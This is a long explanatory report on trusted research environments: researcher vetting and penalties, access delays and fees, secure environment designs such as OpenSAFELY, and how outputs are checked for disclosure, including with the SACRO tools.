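In the United States, the individual researcher bears the heaviest penalties. She faces the fine and the prison sentence, and the bureau can also revoke her sworn status and end her access. If she discloses tax information, the taxpayers can sue. According to a fact sheet from the ARDC, one of the regional centres, they could be awarded up to $1,000 per disclosure, or actual and punitive damages. Sworn researchers face the same penalties as the bureau's employees, but the ARDC warns that the government's self-insurance covers those employees and not outside researchers or the institutions that support a centre.

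The UK combines personal and institutional penalties. The 2017 Act makes it a criminal offence to disclose personal information in breach of its rules. Under the revised criteria, the UK Statistics Authority could also suspend or withdraw a researcher's accreditation for breaking the terms of access, lying in an application, or negligently letting an unaccredited person see identifiable data. It could suspend a whole project after a data breach. Colleagues who had done nothing wrong would then also lose access, though each of them could appeal.

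The organisation that runs the environment can also lose its accreditation, for example if it breaks data protection law or obstructs an audit. This gives it a reason to supervise users and spend money on security, which a threat against individual researchers would not. It may also give it a reason to hide mistakes, so the rules have to require disclosure. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025) record the panel's support for standard incident reports from December 2025. The official presenting the plan preferred that environments report major incidents as soon as practical, with no fixed deadline.

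The revised UK criteria list no separate sanction for the university or company that employs the researcher. The employer might lose a project, and a supervisor is responsible for a provisional researcher, but the accreditation system gives the employer less reason than the TRE to monitor researchers.

All these penalties are weaker when the researcher is abroad. A British or American court has little power over someone in another country unless that country's authorities cooperate, and a foreign employer may not answer to any regulator in the country where the data was collected. The data holder can close the researcher's account but can't take back what she has already learned.

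Both countries respond by restricting where users can work. The Census Bureau forbids researchers to work on their projects from overseas and suspends the status of anyone who works outside the country for three months or more. Under the revised UK criteria, only people physically in the UK may have access, and operators of environments should look for users who disguise their location with virtual private networks. The panel already applies this policy, and in September 2025 it made accreditation of a University of Dundee environment conditional on controls that monitor users' locations. These rules make it harder for someone to misuse access over a long period from somewhere the law can't be enforced against them.

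### Waiting times, refusals and fees

The best official figures on delay come from the American portal. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, counts 317 applications in 2025 and 1,191 since the portal opened. Average review times have stayed within the limits that government policy sets:

| Type of application | Limit | Average in 2025 | Average, December 2022 to December 2025 |
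|---|---|---|---|
| Data from one agency | 84 days | 53 days | 75 days |
| Data from several agencies | 168 days | 129 days | 115 days |
| Data needing approval from outside the system, such as from a state government | None | Not given | 196 days |

These averages understate the total wait because they stop at the decision on the project, before the background investigation begins, and leave out applications that researchers withdrew or abandoned. In a progress report published by America's DataHub Consortium, one research team credited the portal with simplifying the process but described further delays whenever the team had to modify its application. This is one team's experience, but any researcher whose question changes could face the same delays.

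Agencies had approved 76% of applications by September 2024, when the portal had received 823, according to slides from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM). This rate does not account for people who never applied because they expected to be rejected or could not pay.

In 2025, staff shortages disrupted research more visibly than refusals did. Four American agencies paused reviews, postponed their application window or removed datasets from the catalogue. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six of its datasets and cancelled most of the projects already using the others. The six that remained account for about 80% of its applications. The tax service's statistics division could not bring in researchers whose projects it had approved in 2024, because of a freeze on recruitment functions.

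The UK has also had an interruption. In September 2025 the panel heard that the Integrated Data Service, another ONS platform, would stop accepting unsolicited outside applications for new projects to concentrate on official statistics, though existing projects would continue. At the December meeting the panel's chair, citing a report on researchers' concerns about the supply of data, said that accreditation checks whether environments are secure and capable but does not include regular feedback from their users. The panel asked for proposals to change this. It was also testing a single application form for use across different TREs.

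Fees differ widely between American agencies. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*, the bureau does not charge researchers directly, but the institution hosting a centre may pass on its costs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis expected to charge each project $7,744 for its first year in fiscal 2027 and about a quarter of that for each later year. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) charges a project at least $3,000. Its *Fees and Invoicing* lists further charges of $1,800 for each person who needs sworn status, $750 for an amendment and $1,500 for a renewal after three years. A health charity with two new researchers would therefore pay NCHS at least $6,600, before any fee for using the centre. If the charity wanted to link its own records about people to the government's, the Census Bureau would charge at least another $25,000 per dataset, at 2024 prices.

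### Who is left out

The American residence rule applies to US citizens as well as foreigners. Every applicant must have lived in the country for 36 of the past 60 months. A doctoral student who arrives from abroad has to wait three years to qualify, and may have chosen another subject by then. An American who has just spent three years at a foreign university cannot qualify either. Short courses are also a problem, because a master's degree may be half over before access begins.

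Applicants also need the backing of an American institution, such as a university. The institutions that host the centres recover their costs from member organisations or from individual researchers. An economist at a member university may have had her access paid for already, while a small non-member organisation has to find the money itself and may have nobody who has been through the process before.

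Neither set of rules explicitly bars journalists, but a freelance reporter would struggle to qualify. An ONS account requires an organisation's name and email address, and provisional accreditation requires a supervisor at the same organisation. A reporter with access could study pay across an industry but could not name an employer that underpaid its apprentices, because these systems exist to stop information about particular firms from leaving. That restriction follows from the promise made to the firms, so it would remain even if applying were quick and free.

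Supporters of strict vetting argue that research depends on people's willingness to give information. The FSRDC handbook warns that publishing confidential records, even by accident, would probably make people less willing to answer surveys. OMB's *M-23-04* (2022), the White House budget office policy behind the common application, requires agencies to protect public trust as well as confidentiality when they grant access. The mass opt-out by English patients in 2021 shows that the danger is real, but those patients were reacting to plans for collecting and distributing records. Their decision is not evidence that the public wants access limited to researchers with a statistics degree or three years' residence.

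Critics can argue that several of these conditions select for established institutions more than for trustworthiness. A $7,744 fee does not identify careless people, and a university affiliation is at best a rough sign of good character. The conditions could also considerably affect what researchers learn, since the organisations best placed to obtain data also choose which questions to study. The UK is proposing to cut the experience required of applicants without a suitable degree from three years to two. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a Future-Ready Evidence Base in the UK* would go further and make the National Data Library, a planned government data service, a single gateway for research across different fields. That could spare accredited users from repeated applications, but would not by itself change who qualifies.

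The objection is strongest against the fees. A government could pay them for students and small charities, which would widen access without lowering any security requirement. Admitting researchers who live abroad would be harder, because the data holder would have to rely much less on the threat of prosecution and much more on technical controls.

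## How the secure environment restricts what researchers can do

After officials approve a researcher and her project, the computing environment limits what she can do with the records. The Five Safes framework puts these limits under "safe settings". Data holders use three main designs: a guarded room with a locked-down terminal, a remote desktop that the researcher opens from her own office, and a system that runs her code on the records without showing them to her.

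Several of the British rules described here come from SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments. People who build, run and use TREs wrote this specification with help from members of the public. It labels each statement mandatory, recommended or optional.

### A guarded room

Suppose the economist studying apprenticeships has to work in a guarded room. She shows identification, leaves her phone in a locker and uses a terminal that has no internet connection and does not accept memory sticks. She can see every record her project covers. If one firm's wages look wrong, she can open that firm's entries and try to find out why. She leaves her finished tables on the system for staff to check.

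The computer can log when a researcher signs in and which files she opens wherever she works, but a secure room adds evidence about who was at the keyboard. If she lent her password to a colleague, the colleague would still have to get past the staff at the door. SATRE's guidance lists surveillance systems and visitor controls among the possible physical protections, which can help prevent theft such as photographing a screen. But an environment can comply with SATRE without any physical protection.

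Staff cannot control what a researcher remembers. She might leave knowing that a particular company pays its apprentices less than the legal minimum, and only her training, her conscience and the threat of prosecution would stop her from telling anyone. But few people could memorise more than a handful of figures, so memory is a poor way to steal a whole dataset.

The main drawback of a guarded room is inconvenience. A researcher has to work during the room's opening hours, and if a journal's reviewer asks for one more calculation, she has to travel back to do it. A co-author in another city also has to travel there to see the data. The room therefore suits a few long visits better than work done in short steps over many months.

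### A remote desktop

With a remote desktop, the economist sees the same records as in the guarded room, but in a window on her own computer at her university. The files stay on the data holder's servers.

SATRE requires operators to stop users from copying data out through the clipboard. Operators must also block outbound internet connections by default, though they may allow limited connections for particular services. Users on different projects must have no connection to each other inside the system, so the economist cannot pass a file to a friend working on another study.

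Operators must keep tamper-proof security logs. According to SATRE's guidance, these should cover at least successful and failed log-ins, administrators' actions, changes to system settings, and events in which someone accesses data or takes it out. SATRE only recommends that operators record which datasets each person opened and when, so the operators of two compliant environments may differ in how well they can reconstruct what a researcher did.

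Neither kind of log records what happens in front of the screen. SATRE forbids shared accounts and requires multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone, as well as a password. This stops a stranger who has stolen the password, but the economist could still sign in and then give her chair to a colleague. Operators can also limit log-ins to known networks or places, but that would not stop a colleague in the same office.

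A researcher can still photograph the screen. SATRE allows for this by requiring operators to prevent unauthorised transfers only "to a reasonable extent". One photograph would be enough to copy a politician's records. Copying a million records at 40 rows a screen would take 25,000 photographs, which would put off most people, but a determined thief could write a script that turned the page once a second and film the screen for about seven hours.

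Data can also leave inside a file that the researcher has permission to take out. A spreadsheet may contain a hidden sheet, and a chart may contain the individual figures it was drawn from. The researcher might include this data deliberately or not know it is there, and staff have to look for hidden sheets and embedded figures when they check her results.

The remote desktop removes the travel but leaves other obstacles. The economist cannot look up an error message in the same window as her work or download a new statistical tool. A large machine-learning project may need specialised processors, which SATRE recommends but does not require. The *Five Safe Framework* from HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, reports that an early consultation on TREs raised lower productivity as a risk. Like the Goldacre Review, it expects data holders to handle requests for access faster.

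### Taking the code to the data

OpenSAFELY uses the third design for family doctors' records in England (Bennett Institute, 2025). The Bennett Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, developed the platform with TPP and EMIS, the main companies that supply data services to family doctors, and the records stay in those companies' data centres. The institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* reports that the records cover over 58 million patients.

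The institute chose this design because it does not consider pseudonymised records safe enough to show researchers, even inside a secure environment. In these records, a code replaces each direct identifier, but the records are still open to the kind of matching the Melbourne researchers did.

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether people who take a certain blood-pressure drug go into hospital more often than similar people who do not. Once NHS England has approved her project, she works as follows:

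1. She writes a definition of the data she needs in ehrQL, a language designed for querying health records. It specifies which patients to include and what to extract about each one.
2. OpenSAFELY generates dummy data, which are made-up patients in the same format as the real ones. On her own computer, she writes her analysis in a standard language such as R, Python or Stata and tests it on these invented patients.
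3. She stores the code on GitHub, a website for sharing and tracking changes to software, and asks the platform to run it. According to the RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), the platform will not run code from anywhere else.
4. The platform runs her code on the real records, inside the secure data centre.
5. She signs in through a remote desktop to see the summary results and the log files, which help her to find errors. She views them in a tool called Airlock. (An airlock, in TREs generally, is the technical gate through which files must pass to enter or leave.)
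6. If she wants to use a table in a paper, she requests its release, and at least two trained people check it first.

The researcher never sees a patient's record, but some other people do. Developers at the record companies can see the raw records because they maintain the systems that doctors use for treatment. A few OpenSAFELY engineers can see the pseudonymised database, and a few staff can see the extracts that researchers' code produces, to check the quality of the data. The design means that researchers don't have to be trusted with the records, but these developers, engineers and staff still do.

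OpenSAFELY keeps permanent public logs of who asked to run code and when, and of who released which results. Researchers may keep their code private while they develop it but must publish it when they share any results, and no later than a year after running it. The logs of an ordinary remote desktop stay with its operator, whereas a patient group could read a researcher's published OpenSAFELY code and see whether it matched the purpose that NHS England approved. This depends on someone choosing to check, and the code may not become public until months after the run.

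The epidemiologist cannot photograph or memorise records that she never sees, and a colleague who borrowed her account could not browse them either. But a dishonest user could still write a program that copied a patient's details into a log file or disguised them as the decimals in a table. Airlock automatically restricts very large files and certain file types, which makes bulk theft difficult, but a few details about one person would fit in a small file. Researchers also see their results in Airlock before the human checkers do, so the epidemiologist could photograph a table that the checkers would later refuse to release. She would be taking a serious risk, because the code that produced the table would carry her name and eventually become public.

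The design makes it hard to explore data without a clear question. If the results include 300 patients whose recorded birth dates fall after their deaths, the epidemiologist cannot open their records. She has to guess at the cause, write code to test the guess and submit another job. The dummy data may not help, because randomly generated records don't necessarily contain the mistakes that real clinics make. She is also limited to variables that the platform's staff have prepared, so she could not do a study that involved reading individual case histories.

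The Bennett Institute regards some of this as an advantage, because researchers who have to plan an analysis before seeing any results have fewer chances to adjust it until they get the answer they want. This argument works well for a study like this one, which tests a specific claim, but less well for a researcher who does not yet know which variables matter, such as the one in Humpherson's example of wealth and health.

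OpenSAFELY also requires more of its users than most environments do. Applicants need experience with health records, a record of good research and the ability to manage code on GitHub. Experienced users, called co-pilots, help newcomers, but a doctor who does all her analysis in spreadsheets would still have a lot to learn before she could use it.

Few data holders have to provide a system that runs researchers' code without showing them the data. SATRE makes such a system optional. For health data, however, HDR UK's *SAFE Setting* requires TRE providers to let people run analyses remotely "with minimal hands-on access to the data", as well as providing a secure environment where they can work with the data directly. Researchers could in principle use the same method to run experiments on an AI model without receiving a copy of it.

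### Controls on what comes in

A data holder also has to control what researchers bring into the environment, partly because outside data can help them re-identify people. If an approved user could upload a list of footballers' injuries, they could repeat the Melbourne researchers' comparison inside a TRE, where the records are often more detailed.

SATRE therefore requires a process for approving any data that comes in, but the process cannot catch everything. Operators may allow users to paste text into the environment, and SATRE's guidance describes a device that imitates a keyboard and types in large amounts of text. A user could find one footballer by remembering just two or three dates and typing them in.

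The other concern is that an attacker can hide harmful code in a software package. Researchers who use R or Python rely on these free add-ons, which are written by thousands of people. If the environment blocks outbound connections, a harmful package cannot send records straight to the attacker, but it could still damage files, or hide records in a table that the researcher later takes out without knowing what it contains.

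SATRE lets operators choose whether users can install packages directly from public collections, from a copy the operator keeps, or only from an approved list. An approved list is safer, but a researcher may wait weeks for a method that a colleague outside could install in a minute. NHS England's *Secure data environment service* supplies common tools, including R, Python and Stata, and lets users import reference data through a secure route. OpenSAFELY provides fixed bundles of software, which the epidemiologist can also use to test code on her own computer. This removes a common cause of failure, differences in software versions between machines.

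Some commercial programs must contact their maker's server to confirm the licence before they start. SATRE requires operators to reduce and record the risk from such software, and to be confident that it sends only licensing information.

AI coding assistants raise a similar but more serious problem. Many send the user's code, and often other open files, to the supplier's servers. Even an error message can quote a line from a patient's record, so opening a connection for such an assistant would create a route by which records could leave unchecked. A model that runs entirely inside the environment, with no outside connection and nothing shared between projects, is safer, but the operator would have to pay for the computing power and approve the model like any other software.

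Blocking the assistant inside the environment does not stop the economist from using one on her own laptop. She could harmlessly ask it a general question about statistics and paste the answer into the remote desktop, but she might also describe a confidential result to get better advice. OpenSAFELY largely avoids this problem while researchers are writing code, because they do that outside the environment, using data on invented patients. An assistant could read everything on the epidemiologist's computer at that stage without receiving any information about a real person. She would still have to understand the code it wrote, since the public logs would show her as the person who ran it.

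### Standards and law

SATRE is the most detailed of the British standards, but operators assess themselves against it, and there is no formal accreditation. An operator scores its environment 0, 1 or 2 on each statement. The environment complies if it scores at least 1 on every mandatory statement that applies, even though a 1 means there is "substantial scope for improvement". SATRE recommends penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the system, but does not require them, so an environment could comply without ever having been tested in this way.

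The first version of SATRE appeared in October 2023. The second, released in June 2026, added 23 statements on federation, which means connecting separate environments so that a researcher can use data from several of them. DARE UK's *Standardised Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE)*, a page from the programme that funded the work, reports that universities, NHS bodies and companies have assessed their environments against the specification. Some have published their assessments, so outsiders can at least read the reasons behind the scores.

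Environments accredited under the Digital Economy Act face a stronger check, because the UK Statistics Authority can audit them and withdraw their accreditation. The government promised something similar for NHS records in its 2022 policy guidelines, *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data*. It committed to an accreditation process and an organisation to enforce compliance, and said that all access to these records would be through secure data environments, with strictly limited exceptions.

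Respondents to a later consultation generally supported accreditation, according to the Department of Health and Social Care, but progress has been slow. Stotles' contract notice *SDE Accreditation Readiness Audit* names the University of the West of England as the supplier of an audit to prepare NHS England's environment for accreditation by the UK Statistics Authority, planned for 2026.

The European Union has made secure environments a legal requirement. Under its European Health Data Space Regulation (EU 2025/327), adopted in February 2025, each member state sets up health data access bodies, which issue permits to use health data. These bodies may provide data under a permit only through a "secure processing environment", the regulation's term for a TRE.

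Article 73 sets out the main requirements. Only people named in the permit may enter, each with their own user identity, and they may see only the data that the permit covers. The operator must log who did what and keep those logs for as long as auditors need them, and must keep records of access for at least a year. Users may download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics, and the access body must review each download. A researcher who needs only a table of statistics can request it from the access body without using the environment. The body has three months to assess the request and, where possible, another three to answer it.

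The regulation takes effect in stages:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation's general provisions. By this date the Commission must also set detailed requirements for secure processing environments. |
| 26 March 2029 | Most rules on using health data for research, including Article 73 and the Commission's detailed requirements. |
| 26 March 2031 | The research rules for some further categories of health data. |
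| 26 March 2035 | The provision that lets countries outside the EU join the cross-border network, if they give EU researchers equivalent access. |

An EU-funded project called TEHDAS2 published a proposal in February 2026 to help the Commission prepare its requirements. In *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026) describe what an environment should be able to do without prescribing particular products or designs. Their specification is not binding, and they warn that following it would not guarantee compliance with the law.

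TEHDAS2 also recommends that member states encourage a market of specialised environments for different kinds of research. By contrast, Britain's 2022 guidelines aimed to limit the number of platforms that provide access to NHS data. A few large platforms are easier to audit, and the public can more easily find out who runs them. But a researcher whose methods do not fit any of them has no alternative, and a failure at one affects many more people's records.

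Under the regulation, access bodies must have the environments audited regularly, including by outside auditors, and must correct any faults found. The regulation does not set a frequency for these audits. Outside auditors are important because an access body may run the environment itself and would otherwise be inspecting its own work. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the audits, so patients may know that an audit took place but not what it found. A hospital or other data holder can apply to become a "trusted health data holder", which lets it provide its own environment and recommend whether to approve each application. The access body makes the final decision, and the member state must regularly review whether the holder still qualifies.

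## How results are checked before release

Staff at most TREs review every result before releasing it, because even a short table can reveal something about one person in the records. Much of this work, known as output checking, consists of looking for ways a reader could work backwards from a statistic to a person or a firm.

### How a harmless-looking table can expose someone

The simplest danger is a small count. Suppose the epidemiologist's table of heart disease by age shows that the study's only patient aged 21 to 30 has the disease. Anyone who can identify that patient then learns the diagnosis. A count of two is little safer, as the two firms in the apprenticeship example showed.

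Operators deal with this by setting a threshold, the minimum number of people or firms behind each figure. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) explains that three is the only threshold with a clear statistical justification. Most organisations now choose five or ten, to leave a margin for error. Northern Ireland's HBS, which gives researchers access to health and social care records, tells them not to submit any table with a count below 10 (HBS, 2026).

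Under that rule the epidemiologist would have to hide the count of one, but hiding it may not be enough. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* gives this example:

| Age | Heart disease | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | Hidden | Hidden |
| 31–40 | 10 | 100 |
| 41–50 | 15 | 90 |
| 51 and over | 25 | 85 |
| Total | 51 | 276 |

The visible rows add up to 50 patients with heart disease in a population of 275. The totals are each one higher, so the hidden row must be a single person with heart disease. The epidemiologist could recalculate the totals without that row, or merge the two youngest groups, which gives 11 patients out of 101. OpenSAFELY advises researchers to consider merging before they hide anything.

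A reader can also subtract one table from another, which statisticians call differencing. Suppose the epidemiologist publishes a count of 52 patients in a county who take a certain drug. A journal reviewer then asks her to leave out one village with unreliable records, and the new count is 51. Both numbers are far above 10, but anyone with both tables can work out that exactly one patient in the village takes the drug.

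The same subtraction works on averages. In Ritchie's example, the 16 people in a village earn £49,125 on average. A researcher excludes the highest earner as an outlier and reports an average of £32,400 for the other 15. Multiplying each average by the number of people gives totals of £786,000 and £486,000, so the excluded person earned £300,000.

The two tables may come from different researchers who don't know about each other's work. OpenSAFELY therefore asks researchers to round counts to the nearest 5, which turns both 52 and 51 into 50. Counts of 53 and 52 would still differ after rounding, becoming 55 and 50, but a reader could tell only that the true difference was between 1 and 9. If a researcher wants to make a small change to a study that is already public, OpenSAFELY may ask her to wait until enough patients have joined or left the practices to blur the comparison.

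*10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, a paper on how operators choose the threshold, finds that raising it can increase risk as well as reduce it. This could happen, for example, if researchers merge categories to reach the higher threshold, and merge them differently each time. If one table covers people aged 20 to 34 and another covers people aged 20 to 35, subtracting the first from the second gives the figures for the 35-year-olds alone. The paper also finds that clearer guidance on outputs can reduce risk more effectively than a higher threshold.

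Totals of money raise another problem, called dominance, where one or two contributors account for most of a figure. Suppose three firms in a region spend £70 million, £25 million and £5 million on apprentices' wages, and the economist wants to publish the total of £100 million. The second firm can subtract its own £25 million and conclude that the largest firm spent at most £75 million, which is only about 7% above the true figure.

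A common test adds up all contributions except the two largest and compares the remainder with the largest. Under a 10% rule, the remainder must be at least 10% of the largest contribution. Here the remainder is £5 million and 10% of £70 million is £7 million, so the cell fails. With only three firms, it would also fail a threshold of 10. If the last £5 million came from 30 small firms instead, the cell would cover 32 firms and pass the threshold, but it would still fail the dominance test. Ritchie points out that dominance is hard to spot because the published figure doesn't show it, although an attacker also needs to know a lot about the contributors.

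Thresholds also miss results that reveal something about everyone in a group. If a survey finds that all 200 students have taken cannabis, the count is large, but anyone who knows that a student took part learns that the student has taken cannabis. A zero can also reveal something about everyone, for example if nobody in a village earns more than £45,000. Other zeros are harmless, such as the number of patients over 80 with a living parent. OpenSAFELY warns that results of this kind are often the most valuable ones for policy, so deleting them all would remove useful evidence.

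### Which results carry the most risk

Checkers do not need to examine every kind of result equally closely. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, set out a classification that puts statistics with the same weaknesses into the same group. The table below combines it with OpenSAFELY's guidance, and adds a line on code:

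| Output | Usual risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, totals and averages | High | Small cells, differencing and, for amounts, dominance |
| Largest and smallest values | High | They often describe one or two people |
| Medians and quartiles | High | The published figure may be one person's exact value |
| Regression coefficients and test statistics | Low | They summarise a pattern across many records |
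| Graphs | Same as the numbers behind them | A pie chart is a table of counts in another form |
| Log files | Variable | They may print counts or details from the records |
| Code | Usually low | It contains instructions, unless someone has typed in a value from a record |

A regression coefficient estimates, for example, how much wages rise with each extra apprentice, after allowing for firm size. A reader can't normally work back from it to any particular firm. But a very simple regression can reveal the same figures as a table of averages. If the economist predicts wages only from whether a firm trains apprentices, her equation gives the average wage in each of the two groups. If only one firm trains apprentices, the average for that group is that firm's own wage.

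Checkers usually guard against this by requiring at least 10 residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the model estimates. A model with 12 firms and five coefficients has seven, so it fails. A model with 500 firms and two coefficients has 498 and passes even if only one of the firms trains apprentices, so a checker also has to ask how many firms are in each group.

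Graphs need care because the numbers in them are less obvious. A scatter plot may show one dot per person, and a survival curve, which tracks how many patients are still alive over time, may have patient counts printed underneath. OpenSAFELY does not exempt a graph because its numbers are too small to read. HBS requires graphs to be flat images with no embedded data, and asks for the underlying numbers in a separate table.

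Researchers rarely have a good reason to take log files out of the environment. Trained AI models are harder to judge than log files because they can retain details of individual records in a form that a checker cannot read.

### From request to release

Suppose the epidemiologist has a table of hospital admissions that she wants to show her co-authors. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes the procedure at OpenSAFELY, which would run like this:

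1. She checks the table herself, hides the small counts and rounds the rest. She has already completed compulsory training on how to do this.
2. She fills in a request form that explains what each file shows and how she has protected it. She also supplies the counts behind any average or graph.
3. Two checkers examine the request independently. They see the same results as she does, but not the patients' records. Each marks every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected.
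4. One checker notices that she rounded the counts but calculated the percentages from the exact figures. The table shows 50 patients out of 120, which is 41.7%, but gives the percentage as 43.1%. A reader could use that figure to narrow down the true numbers, which are 50 out of 116. The checker marks the file as approved subject to change and explains the problem.
5. She corrects her code, runs it again and submits a new request.
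6. Both checkers approve the table and release it to a website where her co-authors can see it. According to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025), she still needs NHS England's approval to publish it.

Checkers would reject some files outright. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* gives the example of figures for individual family doctors' practices that fall outside its policy on permitted results.

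The checkers are experienced data scientists who have taken a course and passed an exam. ONS also uses two independent checkers for every output, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the second checker work after the first. This may save time, because the second checker can concentrate on whatever the first found difficult, but the first checker's opinion may also influence the second's.

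Green and colleagues also advise operators to clear results once, unlike the early ONS laboratory, which checked them again before publication. They think checkers should look only for disclosure and leave the quality of the statistics to others. A few environments save staff time by checking a random selection of outputs or limiting how much a researcher can take out. Nobody knows how well these methods work. A missing check on outgoing files was part of the UK Biobank failure of April 2026.

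Output checking guards against mistakes. Ritchie's guide assumes that researchers are honest, because checkers probably could not detect someone who falsified results to smuggle out a record. A dishonest user could, for example, disguise a patient's details as decimals in a table, so operators rely on vetting to keep such people out.

### Fixed rules and trained judgement

Under fixed rules, a checker refuses every table with a count below the threshold. The alternative, which its supporters call principles-based checking, treats the threshold as a starting point. *Quantitative Data*, a guide on a website about output checking, allows a researcher to ask for an exception only if the result is non-disclosive and important and the request is exceptional. The researcher has to make the case, and the checker decides.

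Preen and colleagues use zeros in tables to show why context matters. A table showing that nobody in a region earned more than a certain amount reveals something about everyone who lives there, but one showing that nobody born without a particular organ developed cancer in that organ reveals nothing. Banning zeros would block the cancer table for no benefit, while a rule that allows them would release the income table.

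Fixed rules still appeal to statistical agencies, which produce the same tables every year and want every team to treat them the same way. Fixed rules also suit systems that return results without human review. One such system is DataSHIELD, a set of programs that lets researchers analyse records they cannot see, using a restricted list of commands. Preen and colleagues note that some of DataSHIELD's rules are looser than standard practice. For example, it allows largest and smallest values, which a human checker would normally refuse.

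When release depends on judgement, the researcher has to understand the risk well enough to argue for an exception, and the checker has to understand the statistics well enough to disagree. Checkers could also favour people they know or give in to senior academics. Green and colleagues found little evidence of this and recommend better training for checkers to address it.

Ritchie's guide tells checkers to start by assuming that a result is safe, then look for a plausible chain of events that would expose someone. For example, a graph of hourly wages by age might show one very high earner aged 45. A reader would have little information to identify her if the data came from a national survey, but if everyone in the data worked for one company, colleagues might guess that she was the chief executive and read her pay off the graph. The guide argues that no result can meet the opposite standard,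 which demands proof that nobody could ever be identified.

This reasoning is practical, but it depends on the checker knowing what outsiders might know. The Melbourne researchers found matches using football injuries and politicians' operations, which a checker might not have thought of. A fixed threshold also gives some protection against unforeseen attacks, which is one argument for keeping it fairly high even where exceptions are possible.

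*Quantitative Data* reports that all the major secure environments for social science and public health in the UK, except those in Northern Ireland, use the principles-based approach. In practice the two approaches overlap. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) describes OpenSAFELY's checking as principles-based, but OpenSAFELY tells researchers that its simple rules deliberately reduce the need for judgement and that it will not tolerate people who keep asking for exceptions.

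### Workload, delays and mistakes

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) gives the most detailed figures. OpenSAFELY received 447 requests to check outputs between July 2021 and October 2022, and the monthly number rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40. Half the requests contained five files or fewer. Checkers answered 91% within seven days and 49% within two. These times cover only the first answer, so a researcher who had to correct a table and resubmit it waited longer.

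The checking itself is quick. Checkers timed 75 requests in late 2022. About 55% took less than 10 minutes and 95% took less than half an hour. Even if two people each spent 30 minutes on every request, 40 requests a month would take only 40 hours of their combined time. Most of the wait therefore seems to come from finding two qualified people with time to check.

Waiting times elsewhere vary. The Bennett Institute gives the turnaround at ONS as five days, and OpenSAFELY now aims for five working days. HBS allows up to 20 working days for final results and five for conference abstracts. Smith, Albashir and colleagues report in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that in 2023 checks could take more than ten days at some of the busier TREs. Such delays matter most to researchers who need several rounds of comments from co-authors outside the environment.

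OpenSAFELY also publishes the most common reasons for rejecting outputs:

| Reason | Approximate share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts not rounded | 30% |
| Too little explanation | 25% |
| Small counts not properly hidden | 20% |
| Underlying numbers missing | 10% |
| File type not allowed | 10% |

About half of the rejections concern numbers that researchers had not protected properly, although every user of the platform has taken a course on how to do it. This supports Green and colleagues' conclusion that data holders cannot rely on researchers to protect their own results. Most other rejections result from incomplete or badly prepared requests.

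These figures count only the mistakes that checkers caught. An operator could estimate how many mistakes checkers miss by adding tables with known flaws to the normal queue and recording how many get through. Without such a test, a low number of known breaches could mean that checkers are very good, that research results are rarely dangerous, or that nobody has noticed the breaches. Green and colleagues say there is good evidence that researchers make mistakes, but little evidence so far that a disclosure in published results would do serious harm.

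### What SACRO automates

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is a free set of tools for running the routine tests. The University of the West of England led its development, with OpenSAFELY and four Scottish environments as partners.

A researcher uses it by adding a short prefix to commands she already knows in R, Python or Stata. If the economist asks for a table of wages by region, the software produces the table and tests each cell at the same time. By default it looks for:

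- fewer than 10 contributors to a cell
- two contributors who together make up more than 90% of a total
- a remainder that is less than 10% of the largest contribution
- fewer than 10 residual degrees of freedom in a regression.

The data holder can change these numbers. The software labels each failed cell with the reason it failed, and can hide those cells if the economist wants. She can then redesign the table immediately instead of waiting a week for a checker to point out the problem. To keep a failed cell, she has to write a justification. Preen and colleagues give the example "Trust me, I'm a professor!", which the software accepts and passes on to a person, who decides whether it is good enough.

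Checkers see the results in a separate viewer that highlights failed cells in red and records each decision. A "pass" means an output met the minimum tests, but the checker still has to approve it. Results that the software does not support go to the checker without an automatic assessment.

SACRO's biggest gap is in detecting differencing. The software tests each table as the researcher creates it, but does not compare it with earlier tables from the same project or from others. Smith and colleagues call this a major problem for all TREs, with no satisfactory solution. Older programs such as tauArgus can compare related tables, but someone has to describe each table to them first. That is worthwhile for an agency that publishes the same tables every year, but not for a researcher who keeps creating new ones. SACRO also does not yet count the people in each category of a regression, so it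 would pass the model with 500 firms of which only one trains apprentices.

Published test results are limited. Grampian Data Safe Haven, one of the Scottish partners, ran SACRO on files from past projects and compared its findings with those of human checkers. Grampian reported that SACRO was as accurate as a person. The account appears in the project's own report and gives no figures, so it is unclear how many files Grampian used or whether any contained a serious disclosure.

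Later trials have found practical problems. Green's *Testing SACRO in the wild* describes users whose statistical software was too old, and a common Stata command that SACRO did not recognise because the command prepared the data and fitted a model in one step. ONS has completed a 14-month pilot comparing the tool with manual checking, but DARE UK's description of the project gives no measurements. A similar trial, the UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* project, is due to finish this month.

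The tools may save less time than the number of simple requests suggests. At OpenSAFELY, requests that took less than 20 minutes used only 40% of checkers' time. The rest went on longer requests, where judgement probably matters more. The larger saving may come from researchers correcting their own tables before submitting them, since unprotected counts cause so many rejections. *Quantitative Data* reports that all UK secure facilities for social science, and most of those for public health, plan to adopt SACRO.

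### Differential privacy

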